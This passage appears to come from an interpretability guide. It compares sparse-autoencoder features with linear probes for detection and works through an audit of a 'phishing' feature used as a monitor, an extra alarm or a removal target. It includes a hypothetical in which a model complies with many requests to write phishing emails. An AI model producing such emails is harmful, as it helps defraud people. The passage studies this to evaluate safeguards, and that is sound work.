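An explained feature should be used for detection only if it beats a linear probe trained on the same labelled texts. In Heindrich and colleagues' study of answerable questions, probes beat the best single features on familiar data. *SAEBench* also reports that baselines outperform SAEs on several of its tasks. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reproduced the poor probing results on artificial data built so that every concept is a direction, so the weakness can't come only from real models storing some concepts in a more complicated way.

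However, a probe will learn any cue that predicts its labels. The original classifier in the SHIFT experiment was a linear probe, and it learned gender. The features helped researchers find and remove what the probe should not have used. A probe also has thousands of weights to fit, so with only fifteen labelled texts, an existing feature may be the better choice.

### A worked audit

Suppose a feature is labeled "phishing", meaning messages that trick people into giving up their passwords. An auditor collects 15 fresh phishing texts from different sources, and the feature fires on 12. The observed rate is 0.80, and the exact binomial method gives a lower 95% bound of about 0.56.

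This is an estimate of the label's precision. For a monitor, the same number is the share of phishing messages it would catch. It doesn't measure how often the feature fires on harmless messages.

| Use | Cost of an error | What 12 of 15 permits | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Some wasted time | Using the label as a working hypothesis | Read the three misses and a random sample of firings |
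| Extra alarm | Needless reviews | A trial | Count firings on ordinary messages |
| Only safeguard | Phishing gets through | Nothing yet | Test a probe or a group of features |
| Removal | Worse answers for every user, or false confidence | An experiment on a copy of the model | Intervention test with matched controls |

For exploration, 0.56 is good enough, because a mistake would do little harm and further reading will probably expose it. A published finding would also need the counts, the source of the texts, and hard negatives such as a bank's genuine security warnings. If the auditor picked this feature from a ranking by score, the ranking should also have passed a stability check.

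For monitoring, suppose a million messages include 1,000 phishing attempts, and the feature also fires on 0.1% of the rest. At the lower bound, it catches 560 attempts and raises 999 false alarms. Staff would review 1,559 messages, or about 2.8 for each attempt caught. The feature is worth adding as an extra alarm if catching an attempt is worth more than 2.8 reviews. The 0.1% is still an assumption, and supporting it would require testing the feature on about 3,000 harmless messages and finding that it fires on none.

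If the feature is the only safeguard, it could let 440 of the 1,000 attempts through. If it must catch 95% of attempts, testing more texts is unlikely to help, because the upper 95% bound for 12 out of 15 is about 0.94, which is already below the requirement. The auditor should check whether other features fire on the three missed texts, or collect enough labelled messages to train a probe.

Removing the feature can't affect the three texts on which it is already zero, and other features may carry the concept in the remaining twelve. The auditor could give a copy of the model 200 fresh requests for phishing emails. Suppose the model normally complies with 80 of them, and with 50 when the feature is set to zero. If the model still complies with between 74 and 85 when each of 19 matched controls is removed instead, the feature contributes to the behaviour. But 50 harmful answers remain, so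 removing the feature is not a sufficient safeguard. Before removing it, the auditor would also have to check how the model then answers harmless requests, such as a question about how to recognise a phishing email.

The number could also rise, say from 80 to 110. The model may have been using the feature to recognise requests it should refuse. The label "phishing" would then be correct, but removing the feature would make the model more dangerous.
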